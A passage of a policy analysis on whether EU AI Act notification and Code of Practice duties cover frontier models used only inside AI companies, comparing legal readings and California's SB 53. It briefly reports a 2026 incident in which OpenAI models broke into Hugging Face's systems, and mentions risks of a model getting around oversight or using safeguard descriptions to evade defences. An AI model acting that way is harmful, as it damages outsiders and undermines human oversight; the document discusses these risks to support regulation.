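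The Commission has already done some of this through its formal requests in August 2026. It was reviewing the replies in October, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

Signatories can also work out what the Code means in practice through the Signatory Taskforce. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, which first met at the end of January 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*).

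### Published frameworks

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly for the Code. The framework defines systemic risk to include severe harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of OpenAI's most advanced models. In principle, this covers internal use, since a company can develop, store and use a model without releasing it. When announcing the framework, OpenAI (2026) said it also addresses a California law on frontier AI. The company's older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

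METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for other companies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote it from the perspective of an imaginary developer and drew mainly on the Code. The draft also covers risks from developing and using advanced models, as well as from making them available.

Pistillo writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already set thresholds for automated AI research in their own safety policies. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, and in 2025 the company reported that Claude Opus 4.5 could not do this. Like Appendix 1.3, these thresholds are based on a model's capabilities rather than on how the company is using it.

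The public may see little of the Model Reports. Under Measure 10.2, companies publish a summary only if, and to the extent, needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must cover the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards, but it need not include the description of internal use that the AI Office receives.

### Criticism of the Code

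Meta refused to sign the Code, and the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign it, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Signing is voluntary, as Meta's refusal shows, but companies are under some pressure to do it. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

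Companies can also complain that the Code contains far more detail than Article 55 and still does not guarantee that a signatory complies with the Act. But the detail helps providers, because Article 55 leaves them to work out how much testing is enough. Much of it is also more familiar to the industry than it may look. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures with what companies already do.

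In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the people who drafted the Code's safety chapter warned that they had written it for only about 5 to 15 providers. They feared that the 10^25 threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, which it has not done, or to give providers a quick way to contest the classification.

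They also asked for regular updates to the Code, perhaps every two years, and a reporting channel for whistleblowers. The Commission has since launched a whistleblower tool. They wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, which had 38 in July 2026.

From a safety perspective, the Code's greatest weakness is that it leaves so much to the companies. They choose when to test, set their own standard for acceptable risk and decide whether they have met it, and the AI Office may see their reasoning only on release day. The Commission can reply that it receives the standards in the Framework months earlier and can question them then, and that it can restrict or withdraw a model afterwards. That is a fairly good reply for models sold to customers, but a much weaker one for the months when a company is already using the model internally, because withdrawing the model later does not undo what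 it did as an agent during that time.

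## Whether the duty reaches a model used only inside the company

A company may have to notify the Commission before it starts training a model, but the duty applies only to providers, and a company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the EU market. These rules are reasonably compatible if the model eventually goes on sale. If the model never leaves the company, the developer can argue that it never became a provider. On this argument, the developer could train a model with ten times the threshold compute and give it to all its engineers without having to notify the Commission.

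The argument depends on whether any internal use counts as placing a model on the market. The Act does not expressly answer this, and Pistillo, in a detailed memorandum for Apollo Research, calls the question open. He contrasts the Act with California's Senate Bill 53, which expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their frontier models. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the Digital Omnibus left the Act's core requirements unchanged, so it probably did not settle the question.

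### The case for leaving internal models out

The Act's wording suggests that the duty does not reach a model used only inside the company. Article 2(1)(a), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. The same distinction appears in Article 1(2), in the copy held by AGORA, an archive of AI laws, and in Article 3(3)'s definition of a provider, so it is unlikely to be an accident.

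The Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union" (Article 3(11)). The drafters therefore had wording to cover a company that uses its own product, but they applied it to systems and not to models.

The phrase "placing on the market" also suggests a second party. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, describes making a product available as involving an offer or agreement between two or more persons. A company that lets its own engineers use a model makes no such agreement. Under section 3.1.2 of the Commission's guidelines, the examples of market placement should be interpreted in line with the Blue Guide, so a developer could cite the handbook against the Commission.

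Article 3(63) of the Act also excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A model outside that definition cannot be a systemic-risk model, however much compute its training took. Read literally, the exclusion covers a model that writes training code, since the company is using it for development.

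Recital 97 narrows the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of such work, so a model that also drafts contracts for the legal department would not qualify. The word "before" more naturally describes a stage on the way to market, although a developer can argue that a model it never releases stays in the pre-market stage forever. If a company has relied on a model in its daily work for two years, that use is hard to describe as prototyping.

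Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, this exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, so a company that tested an unreleased agent on the live internet could lose the exclusion. That would not by itself make the company a provider, because it would still not have supplied the model to anyone.

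Section 5.3 of the guidelines gives the developer one more argument, though a weak one because the Commission counts some internal uses as market placement. In August 2025, the Commission asked for notices about models that companies had trained or planned "with a view to placing" them on the market. A company that intended only internal use could argue that this request did not cover its model.

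The textual case has its own flaw. Articles 2(6) and 2(8) both refer to putting models, as well as systems, into service, and those references would be partly pointless if the phrase could never apply to a model. The drafters may just have been careless, but a court that thought so might put less weight on the contrast in Article 2(1).

### The Commission's test

Section 3.1.2 of the guidelines lists nine ways to place a model on the market. Eight involve making the model available to customers or the public, for example through an API or a mobile app. The ninth is using it in the company's internal processes, if these are "essential for providing a product or service" to others or affect people's rights in the EU.

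Recital 97 exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect anyone's rights. The Commission used this exemption to define when internal use is covered. A use that fails either condition is not exempt.

The Commission reasonably infers that an internal use outside the exemption places the model on the market, since there would have been little reason to exempt some internal uses if the duties applied to none of them. The conclusion does not strictly follow, because the company might still lack something else that makes it a provider, such as a customer. A developer could also reply that the exemption only removes doubt, as exemptions in recitals often do.

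The harder problem is what "essential" means. If a company sells a translation service in the EU and its model translates every document, the model is essential on any definition. Now suppose the model only writes tests for the software behind the service, and engineers could write those tests by hand, but more slowly. The guidelines do not specify whether a process is essential only if the service would stop without it, or also if the service would get worse.

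Whether the Act covers models used for AI research depends even more on the word "providing". If it means delivering a product to customers from day to day, a model that helps build next year's model is not yet essential to providing anything, and almost all automated AI research falls outside the Act. If it also includes developing the product, a company whose models write most of its training code is probably using them for an essential process, and much automated AI research falls within the Act.

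The other half of the test, on people's rights, is easier to meet than it looks because the Commission sets no minimum. A company that used an internal model to rank job applicants in Dublin would plainly affect their rights. A company that used the model to summarise emails from EU customers would be processing personal data, and EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right too. One project in the personnel department could therefore make a company the provider of a model that it had otherwise used only for research.

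### How Pistillo brings internal models in

Pistillo starts with AI systems, where the Act's text supports his argument. Under Article 3(11), a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU for its "intended purpose". A company that gives its staff in Paris an internal coding agent meets this definition if it built the agent for internal use.

Pistillo finds two more ways that Article 2(1) could cover an internal system. Point (b) covers deployers located in the EU, and a deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, which could include its developer. Point (c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. Pistillo's example is a company that runs an AI research system abroad and shares the results with its European staff. Either point may bring an internal system under the Act, but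 neither creates a duty to notify by itself, because Article 52 applies to providers of models.

Pistillo first considers a broad reading of "placing on the market" that could cover models used only inside the company. The Act requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity". The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and a 2023 EU regulation on products linked to deforestation includes use in a trader's own business. By analogy, a developer that made a model available to its own staff for business purposes would be placing it on the market.

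Pistillo himself doubts this argument because it strains the ordinary meaning of the words and would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. He also notes that the Act's definition of putting into service refers to use "in the Union", while its definition of making available refers to use "on the Union market".

His preferred argument goes through the system that contains the model, in three steps:

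- The models that AI companies use internally are often general-purpose models, and often their most capable ones.
- A model on its own can do little. To do research, it needs access to code, computing power and other tools, so the company has to build it into a system.
- Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market.

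Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve illustrates the second step. It is a coding agent built on the company's Gemini models, and Google DeepMind says the agent has made training those models more efficient.

Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls this part of recital 97 a "rather hidden but significant legal fiction". The law firm describes the easy case, in which a company sells the finished system. Pistillo's argument requires the fiction to cover a system that the company puts into service for its own use. The recital does mention systems "put into service", and Section 3.1.3 of the Commission's guidelines repeats those words without limiting them to outside customers.

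On this argument, a model stays outside the Act only until the company builds it into a system and starts using that system in the EU. Pistillo adds that the opposite result would be perverse, because the Act would cover internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on the most powerful ones. He concedes in a footnote that the drafters may have wanted lighter rules for models than for systems. Recital 110 also gives his argument some support, since it lists models "training other models" among the risks, though a released model can do that too.

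Counting internal use as market placement would also change some deadlines. A company planning a training run above the threshold, for a model meant only for its EU staff, would have to notify the Commission before the run began, like any other provider. But some companies could get more time. If staff in Paris were already using a model in July 2025 and the company released it that September, the model would have been on the market before the duties took effect, so the company could claim the grace period until August 2027. If internal use did not count, the same company would have had to notify in August 2025.

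### Recital 97 as a whole

Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to Pistillo, but his reliance on recital 97 gives a critic two good openings.

One objection is that a recital is not a rule. Pistillo cites a Court of Justice judgment, Case C-215/88, for the point that a recital "may cast light on" the meaning of a rule, but in the same sentence the Court says that a recital cannot itself be one. Pistillo applies this principle elsewhere in his memorandum, when he rejects a wide research exemption based on recital 109 because it would conflict with Article 2(6). A developer would ask the court to be equally strict with recital 97, since Article 2(1)(a) does not extend the Act to models that a company puts into service. Pistillo could answer that he uses recital 97 only to interpret "placing on the market", which is broad enough to need interpreting.

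The exemption for purely internal processes, which comes straight after the passage Pistillo relies on, also leaves his argument open to challenge. He quotes it in a footnote but does not account for it in his conclusion. A system that a company puts into service for its own use is internal almost by definition. If the exemption applies "in any case", in the recital's words, it would exclude many of the models that Pistillo's argument brings in. The only internal models still covered would be those used for essential processes or in ways that affect people's rights, which is roughly the Commission's test.

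The recital's next sentence supports Pistillo's conclusion, although he does not use it. It says that, because of their potential harm, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". In context, this seems to limit the exemption just before it, so that a model used for minor internal tasks would be exempt only if it did not have systemic risk. If a court accepted this reading, his conclusion would hold for the models that Article 52 covers.

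A developer could still argue that "relevant" obligations are only those that the articles already impose, and that the articles impose them on companies that place models on the market. The Commission has not adopted the stronger reading either, since its example of internal processes applies the same conditions to every general-purpose model.

### The exemption for scientific research

Even if internal use normally counts, Article 2(6) exempts a model that its developer made and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company whose models do AI research might hope to rely on this exemption.

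Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly. The article requires the developer to have made the model "specifically" for science, so a model trained for general use does not qualify just because researchers use it. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the Act exempts only until the resulting system or model is on the market or in service.

The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows definitions from REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as experiments or analysis under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product and process research means developing a product or further developing a substance, and it can take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production.

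Pistillo draws two criteria from these definitions, scale and purpose. Small, controlled experiments that aim at understanding would count as scientific. His examples include "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a fault, such as a hidden backdoor, so that they can study it. Models built to study how neural networks compute would also qualify. Finding a better training method to fix flaws in current products would not qualify, nor would making chips run more efficiently. On this view, a model that writes training code for the company's next commercial model is used for product research, so Article 2(6) does not exempt it.

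The analogy works better for purpose than for scale. A limit of one tonne makes sense for chemicals because more of a substance usually means more exposure, but a large experiment on a model is not necessarily more dangerous or less scientific than a small one. Pistillo himself mentions the Large Hadron Collider, where the paper announcing the Higgs boson had about 3,000 authors. He also notes that the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, calls for a broad reading of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work. A developer would surely prefer the comparison with the GDPR, which is at least as natural as the one with chemicals.

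Purpose is a better guide, but it can be hard to establish. For example, an experiment on how networks learn may look like pure science, but the company may later use the result to build its next product.

Few models above the threshold could qualify for the exemption even on a generous reading, because a company is unlikely to spend tens of millions of euros on a model and rule out every commercial use. The most likely candidate is a model that a company trains from the outset as an automated researcher. Pistillo also points out a possible loophole. Because the article refers to "AI systems or AI models", a company could put a general-purpose model into a system built only for science and claim the exemption for the system. It is unclear whether the model itself would also be exempt.

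He thinks Article 2(8) covers research *on* a model before anyone uses it, while Article 2(6) covers research that people do *with* a model. On this reading, developing a coding agent may be exempt, but the agent's work for the company's engineers is not. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises the memorandum, leaves open whether Article 2(8) exempts all of training. An earlier version of the summary put both pre-training and post-training outside the Act. The newer position is easier to defend, since a notice can fall due before training ends.

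### Andrš and the Hugging Face incident

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because they keep it in-house. She starts from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš considers the question of whether the Act covers in-house models especially important if AI systems come to build their successors without human help.

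The incident is good evidence that a model can harm outsiders without being released, but it is less useful for deciding what the Act covers. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation, and a developer would argue that Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. The Commission's test also concerns the processes for which a company uses its model, and an unintended break-in is hard to count as one of those, even if it affects people in the EU.

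*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, but that does not show that it accepts any duty for internal-only models, because more than one model was involved and OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which contains a separate commitment to report serious incidents.

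### Six cases

The table shows whether Article 52 would apply in six situations, assuming each model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. On the narrow reading, a company places a model on the market only by supplying the model, or a system containing it, to someone outside the company. Pistillo does not discuss all six cases, so some entries in his column are inferred from his reasoning.

| Model | Narrow reading | Commission's guidelines | Pistillo's argument | How settled? |
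|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes training code, only in California | No | Depends on "essential" | Probably not | Needs a court |
| The same model, also used by staff in Paris | Probably not | Unclear | Yes, unless built solely for science | Needs a court |
| Unreleased parent of a distilled product | No, if it is a separate model | Depends on "essential" | Only if it runs in a system used in the EU | Needs a court |
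| Does the work behind a service sold in the EU | No, if customers never use it | Yes | Yes | Settled in practice |
| Later internal version of a released model | Yes, if it is the same model | Yes, but no second notice | Yes | Settled in practice |
| Built for EU release, then shelved | No, in hindsight | Yes, while release was planned | Unclear until staff in the EU use it | Notice fairly clear, later duties not |

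No court has ruled on any of these cases. "Settled in practice" means that the Commission's position is clear and that a company would be unwise to rely on a different reading.

The easiest case is a later, internal version of a model the company has already released. The Commission treats both versions as one model if they come from the same pre-training run, so the company is already the provider of the internal version. It doesn't have to notify the Commission a second time, but the internal version may trigger a first notice if none was due before. Suppose the released version took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company then spends another 4 × 10^24 on a version for its own staff. The total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, so on the Commission's approach the company must notify even though its customers never see the internal version. To dispute this, the company would have to challenge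 the lifecycle rule that treats the versions as one model, which also spares it from sending a notice for every new version.

A company might offer EU businesses a service that checks their software for security flaws, with its engineers running the model in California and sending each customer a report. The company could argue that it sold a report, not a model. But the model is essential to the service, and accepting this argument would let a company sell a model's work throughout the EU without becoming the model's provider, as long as its own employees ran the model. A court would probably side with the Commission. If customers used the tool themselves through a website, even the narrow reading would cover the model.

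Suppose the company in the earlier calendar, which approves its run on 1 March and plans an EU release on 1 September, shelves the model on 1 August. Its notice was due by 15 March, when it still intended to release the model. The company can say in hindsight that it never placed the model on the market and so never became a provider. But if only an actual release could create the duty, no company would ever owe a notice as early as Article 52 requires.

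The position is less clear after 1 August. The developer presumably has no further duties as a provider if the model goes unused, but if staff keep using it, the developer faces the same uncertainty as one that never meant to release its model.

The model in California is the hardest case and perhaps the most important. Pistillo's main argument does not cover it, because a company puts a system into service only by supplying it for use in the EU. Sending the code to colleagues in Europe might bring the system under Article 2(1)(c), but the model would still lack the link that recital 97 requires. The Commission's test could apply more broadly, because it does not specify where the internal process must take place. If the code is used to train a model for sale in the EU, the answer depends on whether "providing" a product includes developing it.

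Pistillo's argument requires the model to be used in the EU, and giving staff in Paris access meets that requirement without making the model any more dangerous. Under his reading, the company could easily avoid the duty by blocking access from its European offices. The Commission's position is unclear because its guidelines support different answers. Section 3.1.3 treats a model as being on the market once its provider puts a system containing it into service, while Section 3.1.2 counts internal processes only if they are essential or affect people's rights.

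The company's structure might matter too. Staff in Paris often work for a French subsidiary, which is legally a separate company. If the American parent lets the subsidiary use the model, it may be supplying the model to another legal person, and the duty could then apply even under the narrow reading. The guidelines do not discuss corporate groups.

For a distilled product, the answer depends on how the company made it. If it trimmed the larger model's weights, the two probably count as one model, so releasing the small one also places the large one on the market. If it trained the small model from scratch, the larger one stayed inside the company. The larger model was essential to making the product, but its role ended before the first sale. Pistillo's argument is weak here as well, because a model that only produces answers for a training run may not belong to any system the company has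 put into service.

In this case, the compute used to train the large model does not count towards the small model's total, so the small model could reach the EU market below the threshold. On the narrow reading, the Commission would then receive no notice about either model.

A court could rule on these questions if the Commission designated an internal-only model, or fined its developer for not notifying, and the company sued. That may take years, because the Commission has nothing to decide if a company sends no notice. The Commission could remove some of the doubt sooner by defining "essential" when it next revises the guidelines, though the Court of Justice could still disagree.

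In the meantime, a cautious company could notify the Commission anyway. Article 52(2) would let it argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but contains no procedure for arguing that the company is not a provider. The company would have to state that objection in its notice, and the Commission might still treat the notice as an admission that it is a provider.

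## What the Commission can see of internal use at each stage

Even a company that clearly has to notify the Commission reveals almost nothing in its notification about how its own staff will use the model. To understand internal use, a regulator would need to know four things:

- that the model exists
- what it can do
- what the company uses it for
- how much it speeds up the company's AI research

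The Commission learns from a notification only that there is a model, and a figure for its compute. In the worked calendar, the Commission receives the notification before training starts, when the model is still only planned. It can roughly guess the model's abilities from the compute figure, but it can't tell whether the provider will be using the model by summer to draft emails or to run thousands of experiments.

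### What the Commission holds, from March to March

The table tracks the model from that calendar at each stage. It includes only information that the AI Office receives without requesting it, and it assumes that no serious incident occurs and that staff use does not by itself count as placing the model on the market.

| Date | Company that signed the Code | Company that did not sign | Company that never intends to release |
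|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March, before training | Compute estimate and method | Compute estimate and method | Nothing |
| June, staff start using the model | The same, plus the company's general Framework | No change | Nothing |
| 1 September, EU release | The Model Report, with test results, a description of internal use and plans for six months | No report, but a released model that the AI Office can test | Nothing |
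| 1 March, six months after release | An updated Model Report, unless an exception applies | No change | Nothing |

The gap between what the company knows and what the Commission knows is probably widest in June. The company has some test results and a finished model that staff have begun to rely on, while the Commission has an estimate that the company wrote before training and, if the company signed the Code, a Framework explaining how it tests models in general.

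In September, a signatory's Model Report describes what the model can do and what the company uses it for. If the company did not sign, the AI Office can at least try the released model like any other customer. But the released version may reveal little about the one staff use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often use internal "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Internal versions can also have access that no customer gets, such as permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. Under the Commission's guidelines, all these versions count as one model, so none needs its own notice.

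The update the following March has a different weakness, because between routine updates the signatory itself judges whether its case for accepting the risks still holds. Kwon and Casper worry about a model that its developer retrains and connects to new tools little by little. Each change may look minor even if together they make the model much more capable. The six-month update limits this problem for a signatory's most capable models on the market, but a model that changes every week could still change a lot between updates.

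The Commission cannot tell from anything in the table how much the model speeds up research, because the Model Report's description of internal use does not have to include numbers.

The last column depends on whether the Act covers models used only internally, which is unsettled. If the Commission's test covers this model, a notification is due in March. Kwon and Casper expect EU regulators to rely mainly on the Framework after that, because the Code requires a Model Report only when a company places a model on the market.

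But their argument is in tension with another they accept, based on recital 97, which would bring most internal models within the Act. If that is right, the model is on the market once staff start using it, and the Model Report would seem to be due then, which is June in this calendar. The same would be true for the company planning a September release. The AI Office does not appear to have claimed this publicly.

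### How long companies use models before releasing them

The length of the gap between June and September matters because a signatory's report can arrive only at the end of it. People usually cite the six months for which OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally, but GPT-4 came out in 2023.

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) collects more recent examples of internal use from system cards, the documents that companies publish alongside their models. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional internal use "throughout late-stage training", and that more and more staff adopted them. It also used versions of Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before release. OpenAI mentions internal usage of a "pre-final version" in its card for GPT-5.5.

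These statements confirm that companies still use models before releasing them, but they include no dates, so an outsider cannot work out how long that use lasts. The period may well be shorter than it was for GPT-4. Anthropic published the cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 within the first five months of 2026, and a company releasing models that quickly has less time to use each one internally first. This is weak evidence about any particular model and no evidence about models that a company holds back.

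The Opus 4.6 example also shows that the calendar understates how long staff could be using a model before the Commission receives the Model Report. The calendar has staff starting to use the model in June, after training ends. If the company had followed Anthropic's practice, some of them would have been using snapshots in May, weeks earlier.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected AI companies to keep models capable of AI research internal and 20% expected a public release. Participants suggested that keeping a model internal could give its developer an advantage by speeding up the developer's own research. They also saw pressures to release models, including the need to earn money from them and a culture of boasting about new capabilities. One participant expected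 companies to train a large model, keep it internal, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. The sample is small, but if companies did this, the Commission might receive no notice about the larger model.

### What companies disclose about AI's share of their research

For now, most of what the public knows about AI's role in AI research comes from the companies' own announcements. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, bring several of them together:

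- At Anthropic, AI systems' share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.
- The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.
- OpenAI reported using AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, including agents that help to train, evaluate and secure future models.
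- Google reported using AI in almost all work that involves writing code, and in technical design and research ideas to varying degrees.

Only Anthropic's statements contain numbers, and those are hard to compare with each other. According to Kwon and Casper, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI generated about 90% of the company's code. The 80% figure from the following May probably reflects a different measure rather than a decline. For example, one figure may count all the code that AI produced and the other only the code that Anthropic accepted. Anthropic also acknowledged in its September 2026 post on these measurements that its own models made the ratings behind the 26% figure.

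None of these shares measures how much faster research goes. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites a closer measure, Anthropic's report of a mean fourfold productivity gain among staff using its Mythos Preview model. However, a gain of that size in staff productivity does not make a project four times as fast.

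If staff can now do half of a project's work in a quarter of the time, but the other half is waiting for training runs that take as long as before, the project takes 0.5 ÷ 4 + 0.5 = 0.625 of its original time. It is therefore only 1.6 times as fast. Chan and colleagues note that frontier training runs can take three months or more. They also list limits on data and compute for experiments, tasks that are hard to automate and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. To estimate the real acceleration, they want to know how companies divide their research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. The Commission does not receive any of this information in a notification, or routinely in a Model Report.

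Companies have disclosed more to outside researchers than they are required to publish. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their strongest internal models, which allowed it to compare the risks of internal use at the four companies. This suggests that companies can share such information without serious harm, although these four chose METR and agreed the terms, which they could not do with a regulator.

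### How much early notice helps

The optimistic view is that a notification with little detail is enough because the AI Office can request more. Farrell (2026) argues in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that the AI Office has legal opportunities to oversee a model before release if the developer plans to deploy it in the EU. Britain, he writes, relies on companies' goodwill, even though its AI Security Institute has more technical expertise. The Commission's guidelines also encourage informal cooperation during training.

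In the calendar, this would give the AI Office five and a half months between notification and release. It could ask in March what the company planned to do with the model, and ask again in June. From 19 April, when the model enters the systemic-risk class, it could also make a formal request. According to Mondaq, such a request must concern the provider's compliance, so the AI Office could not use it to ask about the company's research in general. But the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, which should justify questions about whether the model is doing so.

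For models on their way to the EU market, early notice also solves a problem that Kwon and Casper find in several laws. Regulators can demand detailed information only if they know what to ask for and whom to ask, and an internal model produces none of the usual clues, such as customer complaints or press reviews. The AI Office probably already knows which companies to question, since it sent its safety requests to only about ten, so a notice mainly helps it identify a particular training run and know when to start asking.

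The sceptical view is that this works only for companies that intend to release the model. A company that does not intend to release it can claim it owes no notice, and the AI Office may then never learn that the model exists. If the Office does find out and asks about the model, the company can reply that it is not a provider and need not answer. Kwon and Casper describe this as a circular problem, because a regulator may need information about a model to establish its jurisdiction, and may need jurisdiction to obtain that information.

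Even for a model that the company will release, the notice does not cover improvements made after training. The company can make the model more useful for research by giving it better tools, running many copies together or letting it work on each problem for longer, all without adding to its training compute. The company does not have to update its notice for any of these changes.

The optimists are right about models intended for the EU market, provided that the AI Office asks for the information. Its first formal requests came in August 2026, a year after the duty took effect, and no public account of them mentions a question about research speed. The sceptics have a much stronger case about models used only internally.

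### California's quarterly summaries

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) expressly covers catastrophic risk from internal use. Large frontier developers must send a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of this risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The assessments must cover the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and developers must review them before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. New York's RAISE Act has very similar provisions, according to Kwon and Casper.

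For the company in the calendar, California's rule would make little difference to timing. If staff start using the model in early June, the next quarterly summary is due in early September at the latest, about when the AI Office receives the Model Report, which is much more detailed.

The difference is far greater for a company that never releases its model. By the following March, California would have received about three summaries covering internal use, while the Commission might have received nothing. SB 53 would also work better if a company used a model internally for a year before release, because the quarterly summaries are due regardless of the release date.

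The summaries have weaknesses. Kwon and Casper note that SB 53 does not define "extensively" and does not require companies to hand over the test data behind a summary. It also gives the state no independent way to check what a company writes. A summary of risks need not reveal how much of the company's research the model does, so California may know little more than the Commission about acceleration. SB 53 also does not require developers to register, so the state has to work out which companies owe a summary. New York's law requires companies to register themselves, but not their internal models.

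SB 53 lets California's authorities pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The European Commission is not on that list, so it would have to ask the company for a copy. Providing one would take little extra work, since the company would already have written the report, and the Commission would learn more from it.

### Proposals to widen EU notice

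The least disruptive change would be to ask for better information from companies that already notify. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues propose a set of questions about models that do "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure. They include released models that the company also uses for such tasks, and so avoid having to decide whether a model is truly internal. They would give priority to four questions:

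- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

Companies would answer whenever their internal use changed significantly or every 90 days, whichever came first. Our company would probably report in June, when its staff started using the model, and again by September. The Commission could start asking these questions without a change in the law, at least of companies that accept they are providers.

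Answers to the four priority questions would still not show how much the models accelerate research. Some of the proposal's lower-priority questions come closer, such as how long the models work without human steering and what share of the company's internal AI computing they use. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest metrics for this, including how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital. They recommend that companies and outside organisations start tracking these metrics, with support from governments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* proposes that policymakers consider making standardised reports compulsory. Its authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so the idea has some support inside the companies that would have to report.

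Extending the duty to models used only internally is harder, because it applies to companies that place models on the market. The Commission could interpret that phrase more broadly in its guidelines, but a legally secure rule would probably need an amendment to the Act. One of the two possible triggers Kwon and Casper outline is functional. It would apply when a company relies on a model for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. This trigger targets the right models, but regulators would depend on companies to report their own use honestly.

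The alternative is a mechanical limit on how much compute a company uses to run a model. It would be easier to check and harder to evade, but it would track risk less well. A company could exceed the limit by having a model summarise millions of documents, but stay below it while the model made a few crucial decisions about how to train its successor.

Farrell proposes that providers of systemic-risk models should need authorisation before putting them on the market. This would greatly increase the AI Office's influence before a release, but it would not cover models that never reach the market and might give companies another reason to keep their best models internal. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring an independent evaluation before internal use, which would address the problem of internal models directly. Because this would be a much heavier burden,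 they would reserve the stronger requirements for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or exceed some threshold of that ability.

### Costs and objections

The most obvious objection to reporting internal use is confidentiality. A report could reveal a new training run long before the model's release, or show rivals which parts of research a company has automated. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues would limit public reports to broad summaries and send the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. This would also reduce the risk that companies rush to automate when they see a competitor moving more compute to internal research.

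Sending the details to the Commission creates a security problem, however, because a collection of reports from every leading company would attract spies. Descriptions of safeguards are especially sensitive, because an attacker or a misaligned model could use them to get past a company's defences. Kwon and Casper point out that banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators have learned to handle secret information, but that doing so takes secure systems and expert staff. It may be safer for an inspector to read the most sensitive material at the company than for the Commission to store a copy.

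The burden on companies is easier to manage. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a way of reporting on them. After that, it could reuse test results and documents it already produces. But they do not estimate how much money or staff time reporting would take, and some of their questions call for benchmarks that are difficult and expensive to run. Internal models also change all the time, so a rule requiring a new report at every significant change could produce a great many reports, and frequent reporting may encourage careless ones.

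Jurisdiction is the hardest objection to answer. If a company trains and uses a model only in California, the EU has little basis for demanding a report on it, even if an accident there could harm people in Europe. The Commission has some leverage over a company that sells other models in the EU, but using that leverage to obtain reports on a model with no European connection would invite a legal challenge and a political dispute. Sharing information with California would avoid some of these problems, because SB 53 already covers the internal use.

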